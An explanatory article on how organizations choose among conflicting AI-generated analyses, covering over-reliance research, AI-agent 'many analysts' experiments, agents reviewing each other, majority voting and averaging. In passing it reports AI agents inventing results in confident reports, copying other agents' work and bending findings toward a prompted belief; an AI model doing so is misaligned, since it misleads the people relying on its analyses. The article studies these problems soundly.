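# How organizations decide when AI-generated analyses disagree

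## The decision and the basic terms

Companies and public bodies now use AI models to study decisions such as whether to change a price, enter a market or discipline an employee. The model returns an *analysis*, a written answer to the question with its reasons and evidence. Because analyses cost little to produce, an organization often has several on the same question, and they often contradict each other. The *judge*, who may be one manager, a committee or another AI model, decides which one to act on. Research on how judges choose, and how often they choose correctly, comes from computer science, psychology and management, and much of it is older than the models now in use.

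A single product can produce several analyses. Microsoft's Copilot software has an early-access mode called Model Council, which sends one question to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. Repeated runs can also produce several analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents (models that write and run their own code) test the same six hypotheses about stock trading on the same data. Three rounds cost $1,558, or about $3.50 per agent per round.

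Different departments may also use different models. Among businesses whose spending the finance company Ramp tracks, 16% paid for both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. It suggests that engineers prefer one model and sales teams another, but companies could also be trying a second vendor before settling on one. By May, 52% of customers who used either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Okta, which manages logins for more than 20,000 organizations, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. These payment and login records show that many companies could ask two models the same question, but not how often they do.

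### The retailer's price trial

A hypothetical retailer with 400 stores cut the price of its own-brand coffee by 10% in 20 of them for eight weeks. Its managers must now decide whether to extend the cut to the other stores. They have three analyses of the trial, each from a different AI model.

Analyses A and B run to a dozen pages each, with charts and a section on risks. Both recommend extending the price cut because the trial stores sold 12% more coffee than similar stores at the old price. Analysis C, which is less than a page long, recommends against it, mainly because revenue rose only 0.8% (0.90 times the price and 1.12 times the volume gives 1.008 times the revenue). C also notes that a rival near five of the trial stores closed for refurbishment during the trial. According to C, volume in the other fifteen stores rose only 6%, so revenue there fell by almost 5%.

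Units sold and revenue are both defensible measures of a price trial. Gao and Xiao call this kind of choice a *fork*. In their experiment, a similar choice, whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares, accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' answers on one hypothesis.

The managers must decide which analysis to follow. A and B both favor extending the cut, but they may share an error, since both counted units and neither mentions the rival. C may be short because its model focused on the most important point, or because it did very little work. The closed rival might not exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent, confident prose as facts, and warns that users may mistake polished style for reliability. C is unpolished,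 which protects the managers only from that mistake.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer, known at the time or later, against which someone can score an analysis. *Over-reliance* is acting on wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. With a single adviser these errors happen on different occasions, but when analyses conflict they tend to happen together. If extending the cut would lose money, for example, managers who follow A or B make both errors, because they act on wrong advice and also reject C, which was right.

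Both terms refer to what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, and that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. A manager who distrusts AI but signs off on A because the meeting is running late has still over-relied on AI if A is wrong.

### Which parts of the question have an answer

"Should we extend the price cut?" contains at least three questions, which differ in whether and when a ground truth exists.

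Some parts have an answer that the managers can *check now*. For example, a phone call can settle whether the rival closed, and rerunning the sums can settle whether volume rose 12%.

Other parts are *forecasts*, such as whether the cut would raise profit over the next year. That question has a correct answer, but nobody knows it yet, and the retailer will only see the result of the option it picks. If it cuts the price everywhere and profit rises, the managers still won't know what profit would have been at the old price. Keeping a few dozen stores at the old price would give them a comparison, but it would slow the rollout.

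And some parts depend on *values*. Suppose the cut would slightly reduce the retailer's profit but make coffee cheaper for its poorest customers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the company is for, and the answer can't be checked against sales figures.

Models disagree on this kind of question too. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models on versions of one workplace dilemma. A colleague in a responsible job shows signs of impairment, and the model must choose between handling it informally and escalating it through official channels. In its standard mode, Mistral's model never recommended formal escalation, even where patients or aircraft passengers might be in danger. In its "thinking" mode, it recommended immediate escalation in a high-stakes aviation case. Part of the disagreement between models may be factual, such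 as how likely an accident is, and part is about how to weigh fairness to the colleague against other people's safety. Since a model's recommendation can change with a setting most managers never look at, it seems a poor basis for deciding how to weigh the two.

Researchers can measure over-reliance on AI when a question has a known answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is much harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements, though it may matter more there. Most experiments on AI advice therefore use questions with known answers, and their results apply better to the checkable and forecast parts of a decision than to the value part.

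### What the retailer can do

The managers can *select* one analysis and act on it. They might choose it by majority vote, by their own reading, or by a debate in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge.

They can also *combine* the analyses, for instance by averaging three estimates of the effect on profit. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, summarize earlier research as finding that people prefer to choose among opinions but rarely do better than a simple average. This is a reason to combine analyses when the answers are numbers. When the answers are yes and no, a compromise can easily be one that none of the analyses supports, such as cutting the price in only half of the stores.

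A third option is for the managers to *investigate* the disagreement. They look for the *decisive point*, meaning the fact, assumption or fork that, once settled, would show which analysis to follow. The rival's closure is an obvious candidate. If the rival stayed open throughout, C loses its strongest argument, although its argument about revenue is unaffected. If the rival did close, A and B rest on an inflated figure.

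Or they can *postpone*, perhaps by running the trial for another two months. Postponing is also a decision to leave the price alone in 380 stores in the meantime, even though it feels cautious. If A and B are right, each week of delay costs the retailer money.

A team can combine these responses. A sensible one might spend an hour examining the rival analysis, average the forecasts that hold up, and have its own members decide the value question.

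### Being convinced and being right

In its instructions for Model Council, Microsoft tells users that they can compare the two reports and choose "with higher confidence". But the judge can become more confident without making a better choice, since whether the chosen analysis is correct depends, in the retailer's case, on facts about coffee.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave participants AI advice that was right in 75% of trials, through interfaces that differed in how richly they presented it. With the sparser interface, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With the richer one, they followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). The richer interface made people more willing to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

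Their overall results still improved, and the arithmetic explains why. Count a response as good if the person followed right advice or overrode wrong advice:

- sparser interface: 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438 = 61.8% good responses
- richer interface: 0.75 × 0.774 + 0.25 × 0.354 = 66.9% good responses

The gain comes entirely from the AI being right most of the time. If people followed the advice at the same rates but it were right only half the time, the two figures would be nearly equal, at 55.8% and 56.4%. If it were right a quarter of the time, the richer interface would do worse, at 45.9% against 49.8%. A team that measures how often its managers accept AI advice, or even how often they end up correct on easy questions, could mistake the gain for better judgement.

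Expert approval may not settle the disagreement either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a Stanford study, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, yet an independent AI review of the methods passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Reports that give opposite answers to the same question can't all be correct. Such a review may well catch bad work, but if A and C both pass, it doesn't help the managers choose between them.

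### The judge-advisor design

To find out whether advice helped, an experimenter needs to know what the participant thought beforehand. In the usual method, the *judge-advisor design*, the participant gives a first judgement, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement. The experimenter scores both judgements against the ground truth.

Tsuchiya and Baba ran a version with several AI advisers. In their first study, 260 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person with a given age, job and education earned more than $50,000. For each prediction, they answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then read predictions and short explanations from one, three or five advisers, and answered and rated their confidence again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each correct on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. People were right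 about 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

Confidence rose significantly in most conditions. On the income task with five advisers, for example, it went from 3.90 to 4.10. Accuracy was a different matter. When the five advisers split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones in any of the three tasks. (The confidence figures cover all 50 predictions, so they don't prove that people became surer in the split cases specifically.)

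With right and wrong recorded at each step, there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found three ways of labelling them. One, which only two of the studies used, asks whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Ten studies used each of the other two, which label the outcomes like this:

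| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Label from advice and final judgement | Label counting only initial disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | wrongly kept own answer |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | rightly took advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | wrongly took advice |
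| right | wrong | right | appropriate | rightly kept own answer |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The top row shows why the choice matters. Suppose a manager already favoured extending the cut, reads A and still favours it. If the cut would lose money, the manager is counted as over-reliant, even though A changed nothing. The stricter labelling excludes such cases, because agreement between person and machine doesn't show that the person could tell right advice from wrong. It yields two rates. The first is how often people switched to the right answer when they began wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept the right answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. On Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with a single adviser, these rates averaged 59% and 49%.

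Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because studies measure it differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. It counts over-reliance only among people who began with the right answer, so the 1.7% excludes anyone who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong. Other common measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, don't account for correctness, so a judge could score 100% on either by following every wrong analysis. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report how often people agreed with the AI and eight report how often they switched to its answer.

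For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two. If a manager expects a cut to raise profit by 2%, reads an analysis that predicts 12% and settles on 5.7%, the weight is 3.7 ÷ 10, or 37%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, all from before ChatGPT. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The weight measures only influence, so someone who moves 48% of the way towards a bad estimate has a high weight of advice even though their answer got worse.

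Much of this research relies on laboratory experiments, which are good at isolating how advice changes one person's answer but are a much weaker guide to what a retailer's management team will do with three long documents and a deadline. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies of advice between people, and about 82% of them used laboratory experiments. The typical participant in those experiments is a student or layperson who decides alone, within minutes, on advice from an anonymous stranger. Managers in the field studies know their advisers, may take months over a decision and have a reputation to lose. The newer work on AI advice has much the same weakness: 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI.

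Organizations also tend to skip the first step in real decisions. If none of the retailer's managers wrote down a view before opening analysis A, and they later favour extending the cut, nobody can tell whether they changed their minds because of A or already held that view.

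## Why AI analyses of the same question differ

Human experts also reach different answers from the same data. In a study by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams used the same soccer records to test whether players with darker skin got more red cards, and 20 found a significant effect. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data on immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect. When Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about a futures market, the estimates varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty in a single team's estimate.

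The $1,558 stock-trading experiment from the previous section, reported in Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), repeated Menkveld's design with AI agents in place of the teams. Their later paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, added a check with another vendor's models.

### One market, 150 agents

The experiment used 100 agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 running its Opus 4.6. Each agent received the same instructions and a record of every trade and price quote for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares, from 2015 to 2024. It had to choose a measure for each of six market features, estimate how much that feature changed per year, and write a report. The agents worked in isolation because, in trial runs, some had found and copied other agents' results.

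In the table, *spread* is the width of the range containing the middle half of the 150 estimates. The bid-ask gap is the difference between the best prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell. The realized gap is the part of the bid-ask gap that the trader who posted the offer keeps as gross profit.

| Feature | Median change per year | Spread (percentage points) | Choice that explained most variance | Share explained |
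|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Quoted bid-ask gap | −6.21% | 0.43 | logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized bid-ask gap | +4.75% | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31% | 10.34 | which measure of impact | 62% |

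Gao and Xiao calculate that for four of the six features, the spread in the agents' estimates was more than three times the standard error of a typical agent's estimate. Every agent reported a statistically significant change in trading volume, but some found growth and others decline. A manager who read only one of those reports would not have known that other agents had found the opposite.

### Errors

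Sometimes analyses disagree because at least one of them is wrong. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets and had an AI auditor read the full record of each run. The auditor rejected about a third of them for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. That figure includes runs whose prompts pushed the agent to find support for the hypothesis. With neutral prompts, the auditor rejected 23% of runs, and the rate varied by model from 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29% for two weaker models.

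Errors like these can be hard to see in the finished report. In early runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely made-up results, so the auditor needed the code and its output. A team can do a simple version of this check by running the analysis code and comparing its numbers with those in the report. It can also look for figures that don't fit together. In the retailer's case, if the 20 trial stores are of similar size, a 12% rise overall and a 6% rise in fifteen of them imply a rise of about 30% in the five near the rival, which the managers can check.

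Nobody defends an error once it is found. For example, one OpenAI agent in Gao and Xiao's later check combined two data tables wrongly and got a column of zeros. A fork is a choice between options that are each still defensible after everyone understands them.

Removing the faulty analyses doesn't remove the disagreement. One question Bertran and colleagues studied was whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. Among the analyses that passed the audit, some estimates were positive and others negative.

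### Different readings of the question

The instructions on volume consisted only of the question "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. Sixty counted shares and found that volume fell about 4.6% a year.

Both groups were right about what they measured. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and the fund's price rose steeply over the decade. Suppose traders exchange 100 shares a day at $200 and, some years later, 60 shares a day at $500. Share volume has fallen 40%, but dollar volume has risen 50%, from $20,000 to $30,000.

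Agents that chose the same measure hardly differed. The spread was 0.25 percentage points among those that used dollars and 0.11 among those that used shares. This is how a single fork can explain 95% of the variance. With 60% of agents in one group, 40% in the other and a gap of 10.7 points between them, the variance between the groups is:

0.6 × 0.4 × 10.7² ≈ 27.5

If that is 95.4% of the total, the total is about 28.8, which leaves only 1.3 for every other difference between the agents. (The calculation is approximate because it uses the groups' medians.)

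A team can test for this source of disagreement by rewriting the question to name the measure and running the models again. If the answers now agree, the earlier disagreement came from different interpretations of the question. The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread exactly, for example, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed.

The retailer has the same problem, since A and B count units and C counts revenue. Neither measure is profit, which also depends on what the coffee costs the retailer. Asking all three models about profit would probably be more useful than asking which of the two measures is correct.

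### Different measures and methods

Agents that read a question the same way still have to choose how to calculate the answer. In the experiment, many of them judged market efficiency by *autocorrelation*, which measures how strongly one price movement predicts the next and should be zero if prices move at random. Some tracked its signed value, and others tracked its absolute value, or distance from zero. If autocorrelation goes from −0.02 to −0.05, the signed value falls while the absolute value rises. The median change was −0.6% a year for the signed value and +1.6% for the absolute value.

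Whether agents used logarithms or raw values explained 88% of the variance in their results for the quoted bid-ask gap, but those results varied little, so the choice made little difference. For market efficiency, the realized gap and volatility, no single choice explained more than about a fifth of the variance. The 95% for volume was the highest share for any of these measures.

Some of the choices that make analyses differ come before any statistics. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The results fell into clusters, and the differences mostly arose when the models prepared the data. For example, the models handled missing department names differently. They also sorted records differently, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first.

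To find which choice caused the disagreement, a team can change one choice in one analysis to match the other, then run it again. If A's result drops from 12% to 6% when it leaves out the five stores near the rival, then A and C differ over which stores to include, not over arithmetic. Whether leaving them out is right depends on whether the rival closed.

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. If the estimates had scattered, the cause would have been some choice the team never wrote down.

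Relying on a checklist of likely analytical choices is risky because the list may be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 choices from their AI agents' analyses, and about a third were not on the fixed list the team had prepared. At least one unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

### Habits of a model family

Sonnet and Opus come from the same company, but their agents tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the *variance ratio*, which compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals. Sonnet agents split evenly between measuring volume in dollars and in shares, while 80% of Opus agents used dollars. For the realized bid-ask gap, 79% of Sonnet agents weighted every trade equally, while 76% of Opus agents gave larger trades more weight.

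Differences between the two models seem to explain less of the disagreement than Gao and Xiao claim when they attribute much of it to the models. In their own figures, which model wrote a report explains 45% of the variance for the quoted bid-ask gap, where the agents nearly agreed anyway, but only 13% for market efficiency and 9% for volume.

The difference between vendors was larger. Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Where the question was clear, the two vendors' models agreed closely. Both estimated the change in the quoted bid-ask gap at −6.2% a year, and their estimates for volatility were +2.9% and +3.1%. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares. The spread fell from 10.7 points to 1.7, and a company that used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume had declined. The one agent that measured volume in dollars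 found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude agents' figure.

Models from different vendors can also share a tendency to use a narrower set of methods than people do. All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a trend line to the data, though the instructions may have nudged them towards this. In Menkveld's study, 58% of the human teams instead used relative changes from one period to the next. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the human teams' original task, also used fewer methods than the teams did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

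A narrower set of methods isn't always worse. In a blog post also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) points out that some human estimates implied declines of more than 100,000% a year, and that none of the AI estimates were that extreme. But the spread among AI analyses probably understates how far competent analysts could disagree.

### Random variation and settings

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can analyze a question differently each time it runs. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the model uses less likely words. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, temperature and prompt style ten times and found that results varied even at a temperature of zero. Most runs showed no significant relationship between the number of appointments in a department and its rate of reappointment, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that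 there was one.

Rerunning each model shows how much of a disagreement is random. If five runs of one model differ as much as the original analyses did, the models themselves may not differ at all. If each model's results are consistent but differ from the other's, the cause is probably a tendency of each model to approach the question in a particular way.

Five runs can easily miss a fork, though. Using the proportions from the volume question, the chance that five runs of one model all choose the same measure is:

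- Sonnet (50% dollars): 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6%
- Opus (80% dollars): 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 33%
- Codex (34 of 35 shares): (34/35)⁵ = 87%

Even ten runs of Codex would all agree about 75% of the time. When a model has a strong tendency, running it more times is a slow way to reveal it, and running a second vendor's model is likely to be quicker. Cui and Alexander recommend doing both.

Other settings can change the result too. In Cui and Alexander's test, Google's Gemini Flash 3 completed the task every time when the instructions came in one prompt, but never when they came in five steps, because it always got a file path wrong in the second step. The wording of the prompt also matters, and an agent told what to believe tends to report results that fit that belief. A team comparing two models should therefore give both the same prompt, record the settings, and change one setting at a time.

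### Different weights on values

Models can also disagree when there is no data to analyse. INSEAD Knowledge describes clear differences in style among the eight models that advised on a possibly impaired colleague. ChatGPT gave the longest answers and treated a formal report as routine company procedure. DeepSeek focused on liability. Gemini emphasized transparency and workplace culture when little was at stake, but moved quickly to formal safety procedures as the danger increased. Mistral's standard mode suggested a direct conversation or closer supervision instead of escalation.

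The risk of physical harm affected the advice most. The models recommended formal escalation much more often in aviation and healthcare than in finance or law, even when the consequences for the organization were equally serious. Telling them that the manager had a formal duty to report made little difference once the level of risk was clear. A bank's compliance officer, who may be legally required to report, could get advice that underweights that duty.

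Other comparisons also find such differences but disagree about their size. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models reasoned in broadly similar ways but differed in how they ranked rules against outcomes and how willing they were to decide. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports larger differences on a newer test of 100 everyday dilemmas, in which Claude refused tasks rather than lie and xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked.

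Models that seem to differ in values may actually differ about facts. Two models might give safety the same weight but estimate different odds of an accident. To tell which it is, a team can state the facts in the prompt, such as a 1% chance that the colleague makes a dangerous mistake this month, and then vary that number. If the models agree once they are given the same number, they had been assuming different risks. If one escalates at 1% and another only at 20%, they probably weigh the harms differently, and the managers have to decide which threshold they want. Models can also differ because one made a mistake. In the 2025 comparison, Meta's model changed its answer to a standard puzzle about cooperation after rechecking the payoffs.

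### What happened when the agents read each other's work

An organization might hope that its models could settle their differences by reviewing one another. Gao and Xiao tested this in two further stages.

In the second stage, two AI reviewers, one running Sonnet and one running Opus, scored and criticized each report, and the agent then revised its work. Between the first and second stages, 42% of agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Each agent had received different criticisms, so the revisions went in different directions. On volume, 41% of agents moved towards the middle of the group and 40% moved away from it.

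The reviewers' scores could also have misled a team. Gao and Xiao report that reviewers gave higher marks to agents that measured volume in dollars, the more common choice. The spread was only 0.82 points among the top-rated third of reports, against 10.60 in the bottom third. A manager who read only the top-rated reports would have seen close agreement, but only because most of the reports that counted shares had been rated lower.

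In the third stage, every agent read the five top-rated reports and revised again. The agents converged on some questions. On price impact, for example, four of the five reports used the same measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. The spread fell from 10.34 points at the start to 2.09. On market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, but they calculated it in different ways, and the spread rose from 2.43 to 5.68.

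Volume gives the best evidence that the agents were copying the top reports. Two of those reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, and the overall spread stayed at 10.69 points. If the agents had learned that shares were the better measure, those already using shares should have kept using them, so switching in both directions looks much more like copying.

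The convergence can't show that the agents' method was good, though some agents may have improved their analyses by copying the top reports. Agreement is evidence when analysts would be less likely to agree if they were wrong, but agents that copy will agree on a bad method as readily as on a good one. The jump from 56% to 99% on price impact came without any new information about the market, and Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were no more correct than the first ones.

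The choice of which reports to show may also have mattered. AI reviewers picked the top five, so their preferences could have spread to all 150 agents, but Gao and Xiao did not test this. A team that wants to know how far its models agree should save each model's answer before any model reads another's. Gao and Xiao later built a checking framework in which one agent lists the possible forks and a separate agent judges which are valid.

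## Counting votes, averaging estimates and using track records

The easiest way to settle a disagreement between models is to take a majority vote. Two of the retailer's three analyses favor extending the price cut and one opposes it. How much the managers should trust that majority depends on how accurate the models are and whether they make the same mistakes.

The calculations below assume *independent errors*, meaning that one model being wrong on a question doesn't make another more likely to be wrong on it. AI models' errors are often not independent (those of A and B, which both counted units, probably aren't), so the results show how useful votes are under good conditions.

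### What a majority is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called *Condorcet's jury theorem* in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability, p. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

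| Accuracy of each model | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 11 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

These figures apply before anyone sees the votes. The retailer's managers have seen theirs, and a two-to-one vote should persuade them less than a unanimous one. They can work out how much less by comparing how likely the votes they saw would be if each possible answer were correct.

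Say that k models vote yes and m vote no. If yes is correct, k models were right and m were wrong, which has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. If no is correct, the same votes have probability (1 − p)ᵏpᵐ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favor of yes, provided that the two answers looked equally likely beforehand:

odds that the majority is right = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(vote margin)

The vote margin is k − m, the majority's votes minus the minority's. For three models at 70% accuracy, p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33:

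- a 2–1 split has a margin of 1, so the odds are 2.33 to 1 and the majority is right 70% of the time
- a 3–0 vote has a margin of 3, so the odds are 12.7 to 1 and the majority is right about 93% of the time

A 2–1 majority is therefore exactly as reliable as a single model, because the dissenting analysis cancels out one of the two that agree.

The starting odds matter too. If the retailer knows that only one price cut in four has ever paid off, the odds before the vote are 1 to 3. A 2–1 vote in favor multiplies them by 2.33, which leaves a 44% chance that the cut will pay. A unanimous vote would raise the chance to 81%. (If the models already took the one-in-four record into account, applying it again would count it twice.)

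### Why larger panels look more divided

Asking ten more models after a 2–1 split would make the majority more reliable, but the panel would probably still look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often this happens in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They count a panel as visibly split when each side has at least two votes, since a lone dissenter could just be one model's mistake.

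A panel is visibly split unless all its models, or all but one, give the same answer. If each model is 70% accurate, all or all but one of five models give the correct answer 53% of the time. With fourteen models, this happens less than 5% of the time because there are more chances for a second error. Even with 20 models at 90% accuracy, the panel is visibly split on about 61% of questions, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

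Both probabilities, of a correct majority and of a visible split, approach 100% as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues found that which of them gets there faster depends on whether the models are more or less than 80% accurate. The reason is a comparison of two shrinking quantities. Each added model multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, and multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)):

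- at 70% accuracy, the factors are 0.70 and 0.92, so near-unanimity disappears faster than wrong majorities do
- at 80%, both factors are 0.80
- at 90%, they are 0.90 and 0.60, so wrong majorities disappear faster

A large enough panel will be split more often than its majority is right, but only if its models are less than 80% accurate. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 models, when the panel is split on 95% of questions and the majority is right on 94%. At 60%, it first happens with six.

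The boundary is of little use to a manager, because a panel can be split and still be right. In the 14-model example, the panel is both split and right on 89% of questions. A team therefore shouldn't take a split as a sign that the vote has failed.

The margin of the vote affects how likely the majority is to be right. In the same example, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before anyone sees the votes, but only 84.5% if the vote is 8–6. The formula gives the same figure when only two models vote and they agree, because the margin is also two. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a manager is right to become less confident after an 8–6 vote.

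Even 84.5% is too high if some questions are harder than others. Sasahara and colleagues compare a set of questions on which every model has a 70% chance of being right with a mixed set, in which half are easy (89%) and half are hard (51%). The average is 70% in both sets, but with 14 models the majority is right on 94% of the first and only 76% of the second. In the mixed set, nearly every 8–6 vote is on a hard question, and by the same formula an 8–6 majority on a hard question is right only about 52% of the time. To rely on 84.5%, a team would have to know that its models have a 70% chance of being right on the question in front of them, and it can't learn that from an average over past questions.

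Majority voting can also fail when all the runs come from one model. With a fixed prompt and settings, each run is a fresh draw, so the errors on a given question are independent. But p is now the model's chance of getting that question right, which may be below one half even for a model that is usually reliable. If it is 40%, the majority of eleven runs is right only 25% of the time. An organization can't detect this from the votes, because a model with a 40% chance produces the same pattern of splits as one with a 60% chance.

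### Giving better models more votes

Condorcet's theorem treats every voter as equally accurate. If the models differ, the same reasoning gives each one a different weight. A vote from a model with accuracy p multiplies the odds by p ÷ (1 − p), and since adding is easier than multiplying, people usually take the logarithm:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

| Accuracy | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
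| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

A model that is right half the time gets no weight, because its vote is no more informative than a coin flip. A model that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so its vote for an answer is evidence against that answer.

Suppose C's model is right 90% of the time on questions like this one, and the models behind A and B are each right 60% of the time. C has a weight of 2.20, while A and B have a combined weight of 0.81. The odds in C's favor are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so C should prevail despite being outvoted, with an 80% chance of being right. Six models at 60% would be enough to outweigh C, but five would not.

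If these three votes counted equally, the majority would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for a manager who always followed the best model, C. A and B still help the manager judge how confident to be in C's answer. When both agree with C, its chance of being right rises from 90% to 95%, and when both disagree, it falls to 80%.

In a panel of three, weights change the decision only when one model outweighs the other two combined. If those two are 70% accurate, the third must be more than 84.5% accurate to outweigh them. A team whose three models are all between 70% and 80% accurate can count votes, because the correct weights would never overturn the majority.

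### Averaging numerical estimates

When the analyses estimate an amount, such as the extra profit from a price cut, the team can take an average. Suppose the true figure is $100,000 a year. The table shows two pairs of estimates, in thousands of dollars.

| Estimates | Errors | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 130 | 20 and 30 | 105 | 5 |
| 120 and 130 | 20 and 30 | 125 | 25 |

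The individual errors are the same size in both pairs. In the first pair, one estimate is too low and the other too high, so averaging cancels most of the error. In the second, both are too high, so no error cancels and the average is off by 25, which is also the average error a manager would get by picking one of the two at random.

Richard Larrick and Jack Soll use the term *bracketing* for cases where the truth lies between two estimates. People tend to underrate averaging, and Larrick and Soll argued in a 2006 paper that this is partly because people don't see how often bracketing happens. Two independent estimates that are each as likely to be high as low will bracket the truth half the time. If each has an 80% chance of being too high, they will bracket it only 32% of the time.

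The average of two estimates is never further from the truth than the two estimates are on average. It can still be further off than the better estimate, as in the second pair, where 120 is closer than the average of 125. To benefit from choosing one estimate, the managers would have to know which was better, and in the first pair the average is closer than even the better estimate, which is off by 20.

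Averaging two sources equally stops helping when one is much worse than the other. If neither estimate tends to run high or low, the equal average beats the better source alone as long as the worse source's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. Past that point, the team should give the better source more weight. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so a model that is typically off by 10 should count four times as much as one typically off by 20.

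Averaging more independent estimates reduces the error, but each added estimate helps less. If each estimate is typically off by $20,000, the average of four is typically off by $10,000, and it takes sixteen to reach $5,000. If every model leaves out the same cost, however, averaging more estimates won't correct the omission. A single extreme estimate can also distort the average. The average of 95, 105 and 400 is 200, while the *median*, or middle value, is 105.

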